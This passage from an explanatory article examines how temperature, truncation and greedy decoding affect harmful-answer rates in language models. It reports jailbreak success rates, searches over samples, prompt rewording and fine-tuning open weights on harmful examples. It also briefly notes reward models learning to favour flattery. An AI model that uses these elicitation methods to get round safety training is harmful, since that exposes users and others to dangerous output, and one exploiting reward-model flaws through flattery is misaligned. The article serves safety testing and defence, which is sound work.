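Without an adversarial prompt, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 requests at T = 0. The differences between temperatures are small, since one request is about three percentage points, but sampling seems to have made the strongest type of adversarial prompt less effective. Wei and colleagues explain part of the weakness by pointing out that pretraining covers many more kinds of prompt than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a prompt that its safety training didn't prepare it to refuse. Compliance can then be the most likely response, which is what greedy decoding selects.

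Temperature also made little difference in more recent tests on reasoning models newer than GPT-4. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason about safety before they answer, mainly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. These refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, yet the strongest adversarial prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time across five benchmarks. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 had only a marginal effect.

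In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested adversarial prompts on five tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the prompts' success rate in some cases and reduced it in others, by at most 18 points. The test set was small, so a single prompt could shift a result by ten points. Changing the temperature of the model that judged the responses had a larger effect, shifting the measured success rate by up to 54 points.

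Low temperature helps against some adversarial prompts. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one type succeeded 2% of the time at T = 0 and 20% at T = 1. A second type succeeded between 0 and 18% of the time, too rarely to show a clear trend.

These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which lowering the temperature makes the more likely response even more likely. The adversarial prompts that a low temperature stops should therefore mostly be ones that already failed more than half the time.

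Even when greedy decoding gives a safe answer to an adversarial prompt, a search may still find a harmful one. Lin and colleagues ran their search on adversarial prompts too. For one set aimed at Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 25.0% of the prompts, and the search found them for 39.1%. For another set aimed at Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. So greedy decoding avoided many of the harmful answers that the search could find, at least for those exact prompts.

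An attacker can also get varied responses by changing the prompt instead of sampling. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave safety-tuned models 25 randomly altered copies of each harmful request under greedy decoding. This raised the share of requests that succeeded by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Training that reaches further

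If shallow training is the cause, deeper training should make models less sensitive to their settings. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The table gives the rate of harmful answers before and after this training.

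| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered decoding settings, first benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered decoding settings, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial prompts, first benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The tests with altered settings follow up a 2023 finding by a different team that changing the decoding settings alone could weaken the safety of open chat models. Deeper training removed most of that weakness, and in a comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But adversarial prompts still worked about half as often as before. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary for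 more robust defences but not sufficient.

Lin and colleagues got an even better result for a model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when its internal activity is disturbed. Their search found no harmful answers under the default settings. With top-k at 5, it found them for three of the 128 requests, or 2.3%, compared with more than 90% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the sensitivity to top-k comes from how a model was trained rather than from top-k sampling itself.

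Newer methods also aim to affect tokens deep in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training on preferences in stages. This method suppressed text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a reward-based method changed a reasoning model's output distributions throughout its answers to safety prompts. A large change deep in an answer is encouraging but doesn't by itself show that the model is hard to attack.

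### Who controls the sampler

The provider of a hosted model runs the sampler and decides which settings users may change, so it can block risky combinations for everyone. Chen and colleagues point out that it can also monitor use and patch weaknesses discovered later. Users still write the prompts, so fixed settings don't protect against adversarial ones.

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its sampler. Ollama, a popular program for running such models, uses a default temperature of 0.8, which users can change. A developer can recommend nucleus sampling at 0.9 and test the model thoroughly at that setting, but anyone who downloads the model can switch to top-k or turn truncation off. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have, so a weakness found after release remains in those copies.

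People who have a model's weights can retrain it as well as change its sampler. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on 100 harmful examples. Deeper safety training made the model somewhat more resistant to such retraining, but still vulnerable. An open model's decoding settings can reduce accidental harm if users leave them unchanged, but can't stop someone who wants a harmful answer.

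## What changes after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common. If training rewards a fault, top-k and nucleus sampling keep it, and a low temperature can make it more frequent. If training penalises a fault, it becomes rarer but keeps some probability, and top-k or nucleus sampling may or may not remove it. A setting that removes a rare fault from one model can therefore keep a rewarded fault in another or make it more frequent.

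### Reward with a KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that does this best:

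tuned(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Giving answer y slightly more probability raises the reward at a rate of r(y) and the penalty at a rate of β × (log(tuned(y)/p(y)) + 1). At the maximum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Solving for tuned(y) gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as the starting model tilted exponentially by the reward.

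The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to β. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of one in 10,000 and earns a reward 2 points higher than every other answer. With β = 0.2, training multiplies its weight by exp(10), or about 22,026. This raises its weight to about 2.2, while the other answers have a combined weight of just under 1, so its new probability is about 2.2 / 3.2, or 69%. The table also includes a penalised answer that starts at one in 100 and earns 2 points less than the rest.

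| β | Rewarded answer, from 1 in 10,000 | Penalised answer, from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 1 in 730 |
| 0.5 | 0.54% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 1 in 78,000 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 1 in 48 billion |

Suppose the first token alone decides between the rewarded answer and one alternative. Before training, nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the rewarded answer, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces its probability to one in 100 million. After training with β = 0.2, the answer's first token is the most likely one, so every truncation rule keeps it. A temperature of 0.5 now raises the answer's probability from 69% to 83%, and greedy decoding always produces it.

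Behaviour changes a lot with a total divergence of only about 5.7 nats, as we would expect from the theorem on learned imitators.

Reinforcement learning can accidentally reward faults. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model only approximates what people want, and that language models can exploit its mistakes. For example, if raters tend to prefer flattering answers, the reward model may learn to score flattery highly.

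The penalised answer's probability falls quickly as β decreases, but it never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any starting model that gives every option a positive probability, which a softmax always does. Truncation can remove the remaining probability if the answer depends on an unlikely token. Korbak and colleagues describe another target distribution, which gives forbidden texts (such as those with a curse word) zero probability and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. The simplest way to sample from it is to use a filter that discards any forbidden text and draws again. Unlike truncation, which removes only unlikely tokens, a filter can remove any forbidden text it recognises, however likely that text is.

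Some developers weaken the penalty or leave it out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that this can improve performance in fields such as mathematics. Without a penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a training process that tried every possible answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this concentration to maximising average reward, a goal that the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that after training each outcome's probability is roughly proportional to its reward.

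Real training stops short of these ideal policies, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than the exact probabilities.

### Olmo 3 at each training stage

On this account, reinforcement learning could make a model safer or more dangerous depending on what it rewards. The released stages of Olmo 3 allow a rough check. Latif and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and collected one greedy answer to each request from each version. The Instruct versions answer directly, while the Think versions reason at length first. The RL-Zero versions were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the share of answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged harmful.

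| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after example answers (SFT) | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after preference pairs (DPO) | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after example answers (SFT) | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after preference pairs (DPO) | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
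| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Greedy decoding doesn't make a base model safe. The base model gave harmful answers to about 170 of the 436 SORRY-Bench requests under greedy decoding, which never picks tokens from the tail of the distribution. Training on example answers made far more difference than any decoding setting did in the earlier sweep of the Instruct-SFT model.

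The effect of reinforcement learning is mixed. In both main branches, training on preference pairs raised the harmful rate. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of the four comparisons, all but Instruct on AILuminate. On SORRY-Bench, the harmful rate was 3.0% for Instruct-SFT and 3.9% for the final Instruct model, but this difference means little because two greedy runs of the SFT model differed by the same amount. On AILuminate, the final model's rate was about twice the SFT model's, a gap too large for such variation to explain.

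These comparisons can't show what caused the differences. The branches used different training data and objectives. The base model received each request as raw text to continue, while later stages received it in a chat format. The length limits also differed, from 1,024 tokens for Instruct to 4,096 for RL-Zero and 12,000 for Think. The general RL-Zero model may have complied so often because it was rewarded for satisfying users, or because it could give a complete answer where the base model rambled.

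Even the ranking of those two models depends on the judge. In a separate comparison with a different protocol, Haiku judged 67% of the general RL-Zero model's answers harmful, compared with 50% of the base model's. Two other judges reversed the order, with a GPT model giving rates of 31% and 33% and a Claude Opus model giving 21% and 28%. SORRY-Bench's own judge ranked the models in the same order as Haiku, with the RL-Zero model fulfilling 89.0% of requests and the base model 55.4%. Under all of these judges, though, both models gave harmful answers at least a fifth of the time.

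Part of the gap between Think and Instruct may come from the reasoning itself. Alibaba's Qwen3 models let a user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tried both modes at four sizes:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

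The harmful rate rose at every size, although the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. Since the weights are identical in each pair, a difference in training can't explain these increases.

Commercial models did better, but their harmful answers weren't confined to the far tail either. Latif and colleagues set no temperature for these models, so the providers' own settings applied. By Haiku's labels, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2.5% of AILuminate requests, Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 to 4.3%. On SORRY-Bench, the rates were 3.4% for GPT-5.5, 5.5% for Opus and 4.8% for Sonnet. The GPT-5.5 figures are slightly too low because they count blocked and empty responses as safe. Without those responses, its rates would be 3.0% on AILuminate and 4.3% on SORRY-Bench.

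If the average query risk is several percent, the requests can't all have a one-in-a-million risk. At least some must be as risky as the average, and a few may be far riskier. Rewording also had a large effect. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, the most effective style raised the share that Opus 4.8 fulfilled from 23.2% to 58.5%, according to the benchmark's own judge. These tests measure answers to harmful requests, so they don't show how often the same models misbehave as agents on ordinary tasks.

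### How much is left to truncate

Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the distribution. Training makes the model sample high-scoring answers more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. Researchers track this narrowing with the average entropy of the next-token distribution, from which the branching factor is calculated.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If entropy was measured in nats, the branching factor fell from 1.21 to 1.07. The first entropy matches a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and the second matches a choice between 98.7% and 1.3%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep only the top token in both cases. These entropies are averages, though, so the agent may have been nearly certain about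 most tokens and still quite uncertain about a few.

Even when the distribution is narrow, truncation can change a long output. If every step were a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 98.7% and 1.3%, pure sampling would pick the less likely token at least once in 100 steps about 73% of the time. Truncation would prevent all of these choices, whether they would have led to errors or avoided them.

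Several other teams have found a similar narrowing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says that entropy often fell rapidly in early experiments, and that adding a term to the training objective to slow the fall improved test results. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes rapid entropy collapse as a frequent problem when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work which found that performance rises predictably as entropy falls, which suggests that training gains accuracy by reducing variety.

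Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why entropy tends to collapse under one common algorithm, GRPO, while two related ones, DAPO and GSPO, preserve it better. In a later run of the search agent in *What Broke & Why*, entropy rose too far instead. Knowing that a model is "RL-tuned" therefore isn't enough to tell how much truncation will change its output.

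Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of narrowing in a finished model. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor for story writing at each stage of one open training pipeline. Training on example answers reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and reinforcement learning on human preferences reduced it only to 2.17. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning, had the same effect. In the older Olmo 2 family, the larger drop came from example answers in the 7B model and from preference pairs in the 13B model.

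Narrower models were also less sensitive to their settings on science and mathematics questions. When Yang and colleagues moved from T = 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 to pure sampling, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | Pure sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

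The smaller tuned model lost 12.5 points, so the settings can still matter after tuning. Yang and colleagues calculated the branching factors after nucleus sampling at 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, so a low branching factor is weak evidence of how much probability those tokens retain.

A model whose output varies little on ordinary prompts can vary more when something unexpected happens. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by feedback from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the feedback invalidated part of the plan than when it matched expectations, though the effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. Truncation may therefore leave an agent more options when its plan has failed than when the plan is working.

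Greedy decoding can also prevent a reasoning model from finishing its answer. In tests by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, did not reach a final answer on 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Its unfinished responses had a median length of about 58,000 characters, and 87% of them repeated a 120-character passage at least three times. With T = 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, it finished 97.1% of its answers on a smaller set of harmful requests. Among the finished greedy answers on AILuminate, 18.3% were harmful. Counting the unfinished ones as safe would have lowered that to 11.7% without any change in the model's tendency to comply.

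### Likelihood against reward

The formula for the ideal policy also implies a trade-off. Taking logarithms gives

log tuned(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

An answer can be likely under the tuned model because the starting model already favoured it or because it earns a high reward. With β = 0.2, one extra point of reward makes up for a starting probability 148 times lower.

In the study of tuned Llama 2 models mentioned earlier, Tan and colleagues prove that this becomes a trade-off between averages in a large enough collection of answers. By the law of large numbers, the average of log tuned(y) settles near a fixed value, so if one such collection has a higher average log-probability under the starting model than another, its average reward must be correspondingly lower.

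The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had tuned for helpfulness. The model generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, under five truncation settings and five temperatures. Across collections resampled from these answers, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. At a temperature of 1, every truncation rule produced text with a higher probability under the starting model and a lower score from the reward model than pure sampling did. Raising the temperature lowered the probability and raised the reward.

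Tightening the sampling settings can therefore lose part of what the reward added. In principle, a low temperature strengthens the influence of both the starting model's preference and the reward. In this experiment, the starting model's preference had the stronger effect. The reward was for helpfulness, and a more helpful answer to a harmful request may be more dangerous. If the reward had been for refusing harmful requests, the same shift could have weakened the refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

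The trade-off doesn't hold for individual answers, which tended to score higher when the starting model was more likely to produce them (rank correlation 0.38). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern among individuals reverses among group averages. An operator therefore can't use the trade-off to predict whether a particular likely answer is good or bad.

### Training on truncated samples

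Decoding settings also matter during reinforcement learning, because the training scores answers that the model samples. GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-V3.2, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If top-k or nucleus sampling excludes a token at a given step, the model can't sample it there, so no reward or penalty applies to that choice directly.

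There is still good reason to truncate during training, because the reward usually applies to the whole answer, so a stray nonsense token in an otherwise correct solution would be rewarded too. The DeepSeek researchers use top-k or nucleus sampling in training to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming targets. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier method that restricts training to the nucleus of a copy of the model, which it updates only periodically.

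However, truncation distorts the weights GRPO gives to tokens. Each weight is the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability when the sampler drew it. In the five-token example, nucleus sampling at 0.9 draws A with probability 0.526, but the untruncated model gives A a probability of 0.50. The ratio is then 0.95 even if the model hasn't changed. DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, saves the allowed set from each sampling step and applies it to the current model too. Both probabilities are then 0.526 and the ratio is 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that nucleus sampling with this mask helped the model keep to one language during training.

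The mask further reduces training's effect on D and E, the tokens the sampler never draws. Without the mask, raising the probability of A lowers the logits of all the other tokens, including D and E. The mask leaves D and E out of the calculation, so a training step puts no direct pressure on their logits. Their probabilities can still change, because all tokens share the same network and the logits of A, B and C move. But the reward doesn't specifically discourage a harmful answer that begins with E, and E becomes possible again if the operator later turns truncation off.

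Latif and colleagues had the mismatch when they used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B to refuse more harmful requests. They sampled answers at T = 0.7 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, but calculated the probabilities from the unmodified logits without correcting for the difference. This biased their estimate of the KL divergence from the starting model. Training lowered the harmful rate only from 15.4% to 15.2%, but nothing shows that the mismatch was why the drop was so small.

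Those sampling settings could also hide a fairly common fault during training. Suppose one token decides whether a model refuses, and the model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time at T = 1. A temperature of 0.7 lowers that to 4.2%. If nucleus sampling at 0.95 is applied next, it keeps only the refusal, which now has a probability of 95.8%. Every sampled answer is then a refusal with the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from this request. After training, a user who samples at T = 1 without truncation could still get a harmful answer 10% of the time.

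If the model instead complied 90% of the time, it would never sample a refusal under the same settings, so training could never reward one. Latif and colleagues make a related point about small training sets, which is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical rewards, even if every answer is harmful.

Pure sampling would reveal the 10% fault quickly, because a group of eight answers would include at least one harmful answer 57% of the time. But if the query risk were one in a million, even 80 groups of eight would have only about a 0.06% chance of including a harmful answer.

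## How should decoding be set and tested where safety matters?

Operators should normally keep the settings a developer recommends, and test the model at both those settings and looser ones. Tight settings have drawbacks and don't reliably reduce harmful answers, and they aren't available on some of the newest commercial models. A good test includes many answers to each prompt if the model samples, and many different prompts if it decodes greedily.

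### Who can still change the settings

On their most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic now give callers little or no control over sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they switch reasoning off. The guide gives no reason for this rule. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let developers switch reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. OpenAI also rejects requests to switch reasoning off in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the rule probably applies to them too.

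Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has a similar rule. Callers should omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. Anthropic was more permissive with earlier Claude models. In 2025, it let callers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. For customers who use Claude Fable 5.1 through Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature, 0.99 as the only permitted top-p, and no permitted top-k.

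Under these rules, outside researchers can't compare greedy decoding with sampling on such a model. OpenAI also withholds token probabilities while GPT-6 models are reasoning, so researchers have to sample answers and count the harmful ones.

A sweep can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who varied the temperature through OpenRouter would test the same settings repeatedly and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

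Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes temperature as a setting that callers can change, but it is a general guide, and the newest Gemini models may have their own rules.

Open models come with suggested settings, which users can change. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults for three such models. The table shows these, along with the defaults for Llama 3.1 8B from the search experiment described earlier. The last column shows how many tokens each setting would keep in the five-token example if the software applies temperature first.

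| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 |
| Seed-OSS 36B Instruct | 1.1 | 0.95 | not listed | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.9 | not listed | 2 |

The "default settings" behind a safety result can therefore be quite different from one model to another. The Qwen3-Next Instruct defaults are the same settings at which Kaya found that safety labels often changed between runs.

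### What tight settings cost

The most visible drawback of a low temperature is repetition. *Temperature*, a guide from the model developer Cohere, describes repetition as a sign that the temperature may be too low. Google Cloud suggests raising the temperature if answers are too generic or too short, or if the model gives a fallback response.

Tight settings also reduce variety. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Control the Temperature* that a user who can draw several different answers can pick the best one. Comparing answers is also an easy way to notice that a model is unsure. Suppose a model asked about a medicine gives the wrong dose 51% of the time and the right dose 49% of the time. Ten samples at T = 1 would include both doses 99.8% of the time, which would warn anyone who compared them. Greedy decoding would give the same wrong dose all ten times, so comparing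 the answers would give no warning.

If 10,000 people asked the question in the same words, greedy decoding would give all of them the wrong dose, compared with about 5,100 at T = 1. But an error that appears every time is easy to reproduce and report, and tests that include the question are more likely to catch it.

### Temperature zero on a real server

Greedy decoding on a real server doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, as in the OLMo sweep. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and doesn't guarantee identical output when a caller fixes the seed, the number that determines the random draws. Cohere says that a temperature of 0 always gives the same output, which is true of the mathematical rule but not of every server.

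The main cause is rounding. In one common 16-bit number format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 2,050. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When a refusal and a compliant opening are nearly tied, how busy the server is can therefore change which one greedy decoding picks, so it may refuse one user and help another with the same prompt.

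Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. At temperature zero, strict checking keeps a proposed token only if the main model would have chosen it too, so in theory the draft model affects only the speed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether an unsafe draft model could still make the answers less safe.

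The main experiment used three pairs of small open models. With strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 answers were identical to those the main model gave alone, and Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. Only 10 of the 267 answers that differed changed their safety label. In a further test, replacing an ordinary draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers left the text unchanged in all 4,006 cases. Switching to another 16-bit format changed 36–53% of the output but moved no safety rate by more than three percentage points.

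Kadadekar also tried a looser checking rule, under which only two to four of 953 prompts changed label for each pair of models. This is good evidence that the average effect was small, but little evidence about rare harm. Even if all four changes had been from safe to unsafe, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The results also don't cover temperatures above zero.

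### Decoding with a safety signal

Truncation ranks tokens by probability alone, so it can remove a refusal as easily as a harmful opening. Other decoding methods add information about which tokens are likely to lead to harm. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when an adversarial prompt makes compliance the most likely response, refusal openings are often still among the top tokens. Their method makes those openings more likely:

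1. Before deployment, the model answers 36 harmful requests, and GPT-4 filters the answers so that only refusals remain. Training a copy of the model on these refusals produces a more cautious "expert".
2. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the original model and the expert both rank the vocabulary. The sampler goes down the two lists together until they have at least five tokens in common, and allows only those.
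3. Each allowed token gets the score P(i) + α × (E(i) − P(i)), where P is its probability under the original model, E is its probability under the expert, and α is 3. The sampler rescales the scores to add up to 1.
4. From the third token on, the original model continues alone with ordinary decoding.

Suppose that, for a harmful request, the original model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.60 and a refusal 0.30, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.50. The compliant opening scores 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15 and the refusal scores 0.30 + 3 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.90, so greedy decoding picks the refusal. Without the expert, greedy decoding would comply, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep both openings, with compliance twice as likely as refusal. On a harmless request the two models should mostly agree, so the scores change little.

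Xu and colleagues tested six types of adversarial prompt, using greedy decoding after the first two tokens. The table gives the range of success rates across the six types, along with scores out of 10 on a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 40–100% | 0–9% | 6.70 | 6.63 | 7% |
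| Llama 2 7B | 0–32% | 0–4% | 6.38 | 6.07 | 3% |

These improvements are much larger than any that the sweeps found from lowering the temperature. However, the success rates come from matching stock refusal phrases, so an answer that refuses and then complies still counts as safe. Xu and colleagues report that this happened in 31 of 250 responses. GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna's answers suggest that most of the improvement was still real. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for the six types fell from between 3.6 and 4.9 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

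SafeDecoding works on the first two tokens because safety training has most of its effect there, so it can't stop an answer that turns harmful later. It also requires that the model already give a refusal some probability.

Some newer methods intervene later in the answer. Li and colleagues describe ReasoningGuard, which inserts safety reminders during a model's reasoning. They also cite CARE, a 2025 method that can roll back text during decoding. Kadadekar mentions another design that uses speculative sampling as a defence, with a small safety-tuned draft model.

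A learned signal can also improve accuracy. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a shopping problem in which the model has to fill in the price of a pair of cleats. The most likely number, 20, leads to the right total, while another fairly likely number, 30, leads to a wrong one. Truncation may keep both, because a token's probability doesn't show whether it is a harmless variation or a mistake. The researchers define the sampling risk at a position as

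(accuracy if the model continues greedily) − (average accuracy if it samples one token first and then continues greedily)

If the greedy continuation is right and 30% of the sampled tokens lead to a wrong answer, the sampling risk is 0.3. The sampler uses a small classifier trained to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activity. It uses greedy decoding at those positions and a high temperature elsewhere. On three sets of mathematics problems, this method gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone, mainly at high temperatures. The tests didn't include harmful requests. A safety version would need a reliable label for harm at each position, which is much harder to get than the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

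### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws n independent answers to one prompt and finds nothing harmful. If the query risk is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit on r with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. After 10,000 harmless answers, the query risk is probably below 0.0003, which still allows up to 300 harmful answers in a million. Ruling out a risk above one in a million takes about three million harmless answers, so importance sampling and forecasting are useful for very rare harm.

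The same 10,000 answers can support different conclusions, depending on how the tester spreads them over prompts:

| Test with no harmful answers | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 10,000 samples | The risk on this prompt is below 0.03% |
| 100 prompts, 100 samples each | The average risk over these prompts is below 0.03%, but the risk on any one of them could be 3% |
| 10,000 random prompts from real use, one answer each | The overall rate in such use is below 0.03%, but a few prompts could be very dangerous |
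| One prompt, 10,000 greedy repeats | Almost nothing that the first answer didn't show |

The rule of three assumes independent samples, but greedy repeats are one answer copied 10,000 times, apart from rounding effects. The sample size is therefore 1, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 95%. The tester does learn that this exact prompt nearly always gets a harmless answer under greedy decoding, but that was already likely after a single run.

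Rewritten prompts are only partly independent. If a tester writes 25 versions of each of 400 requests and every version of a request gets the same outcome, the 10,000 answers count as only 400 independent observations, and the limit is about 0.75% instead of 0.03%. In practice, versions of the same request often get different outcomes, so the right limit lies between the two.

The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses one in five, the limit after 10,000 apparently clean answers rises from 0.03% to about 0.0375%. The limit also rises if the test finds harm, to about 4.7/n for one harmful answer in n and about 6.3/n for two.

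### A testing protocol

No single test covers every case, but the following steps would avoid most of the problems described so far:

1. Record the temperature, the truncation rules and their order, the number format, the software version and the system prompt. With a hosted model, check the documentation to make sure that the service applies the settings instead of ignoring them.

2. Test at the settings that users will get, with the same system prompt and length limit. A developer of an open model should also test other settings that users are likely to choose.

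3. Test the same prompts at T = 1 without truncation, where the service allows it. This can expose weaknesses that greedy decoding hides. If the model complies with a request 40% of the time at T = 1, for example, ten samples will include a harmful answer 99.4% of the time.

4. If the deployed model samples, draw many answers to each prompt. Even the twenty per request in Larsen's study would usually miss a 1% risk. A tester with a limited budget could start with twenty answers to every prompt, then draw thousands of new ones for the prompts where harm would be most serious.

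5. If the deployed model decodes greedily, spend the budget on different prompts. These should include random requests from real use, ordinary rewordings and adversarial prompts. Report the results for each group separately, because only the random requests give an estimate of the overall rate.

6. Compare settings prompt by prompt. If a tighter setting makes 15 answers safe that were harmful before and 5 answers harmful that were safe before, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Prompts with the same label at both settings don't affect this calculation, so random differences between two sets of prompts can't hide the effect.

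7. Count refusals, harmful answers, incoherent answers and unfinished answers separately. People should read every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest, so that they can estimate both false alarms and misses.

8. If harm appears only at looser settings, treat it as a fault in the model. Further training, such as latent adversarial training, can lower the probability of the harmful answer itself, and a filter can block it at any setting. After any such change, or a change to the serving software, run the test again with new prompts as well as the old ones.
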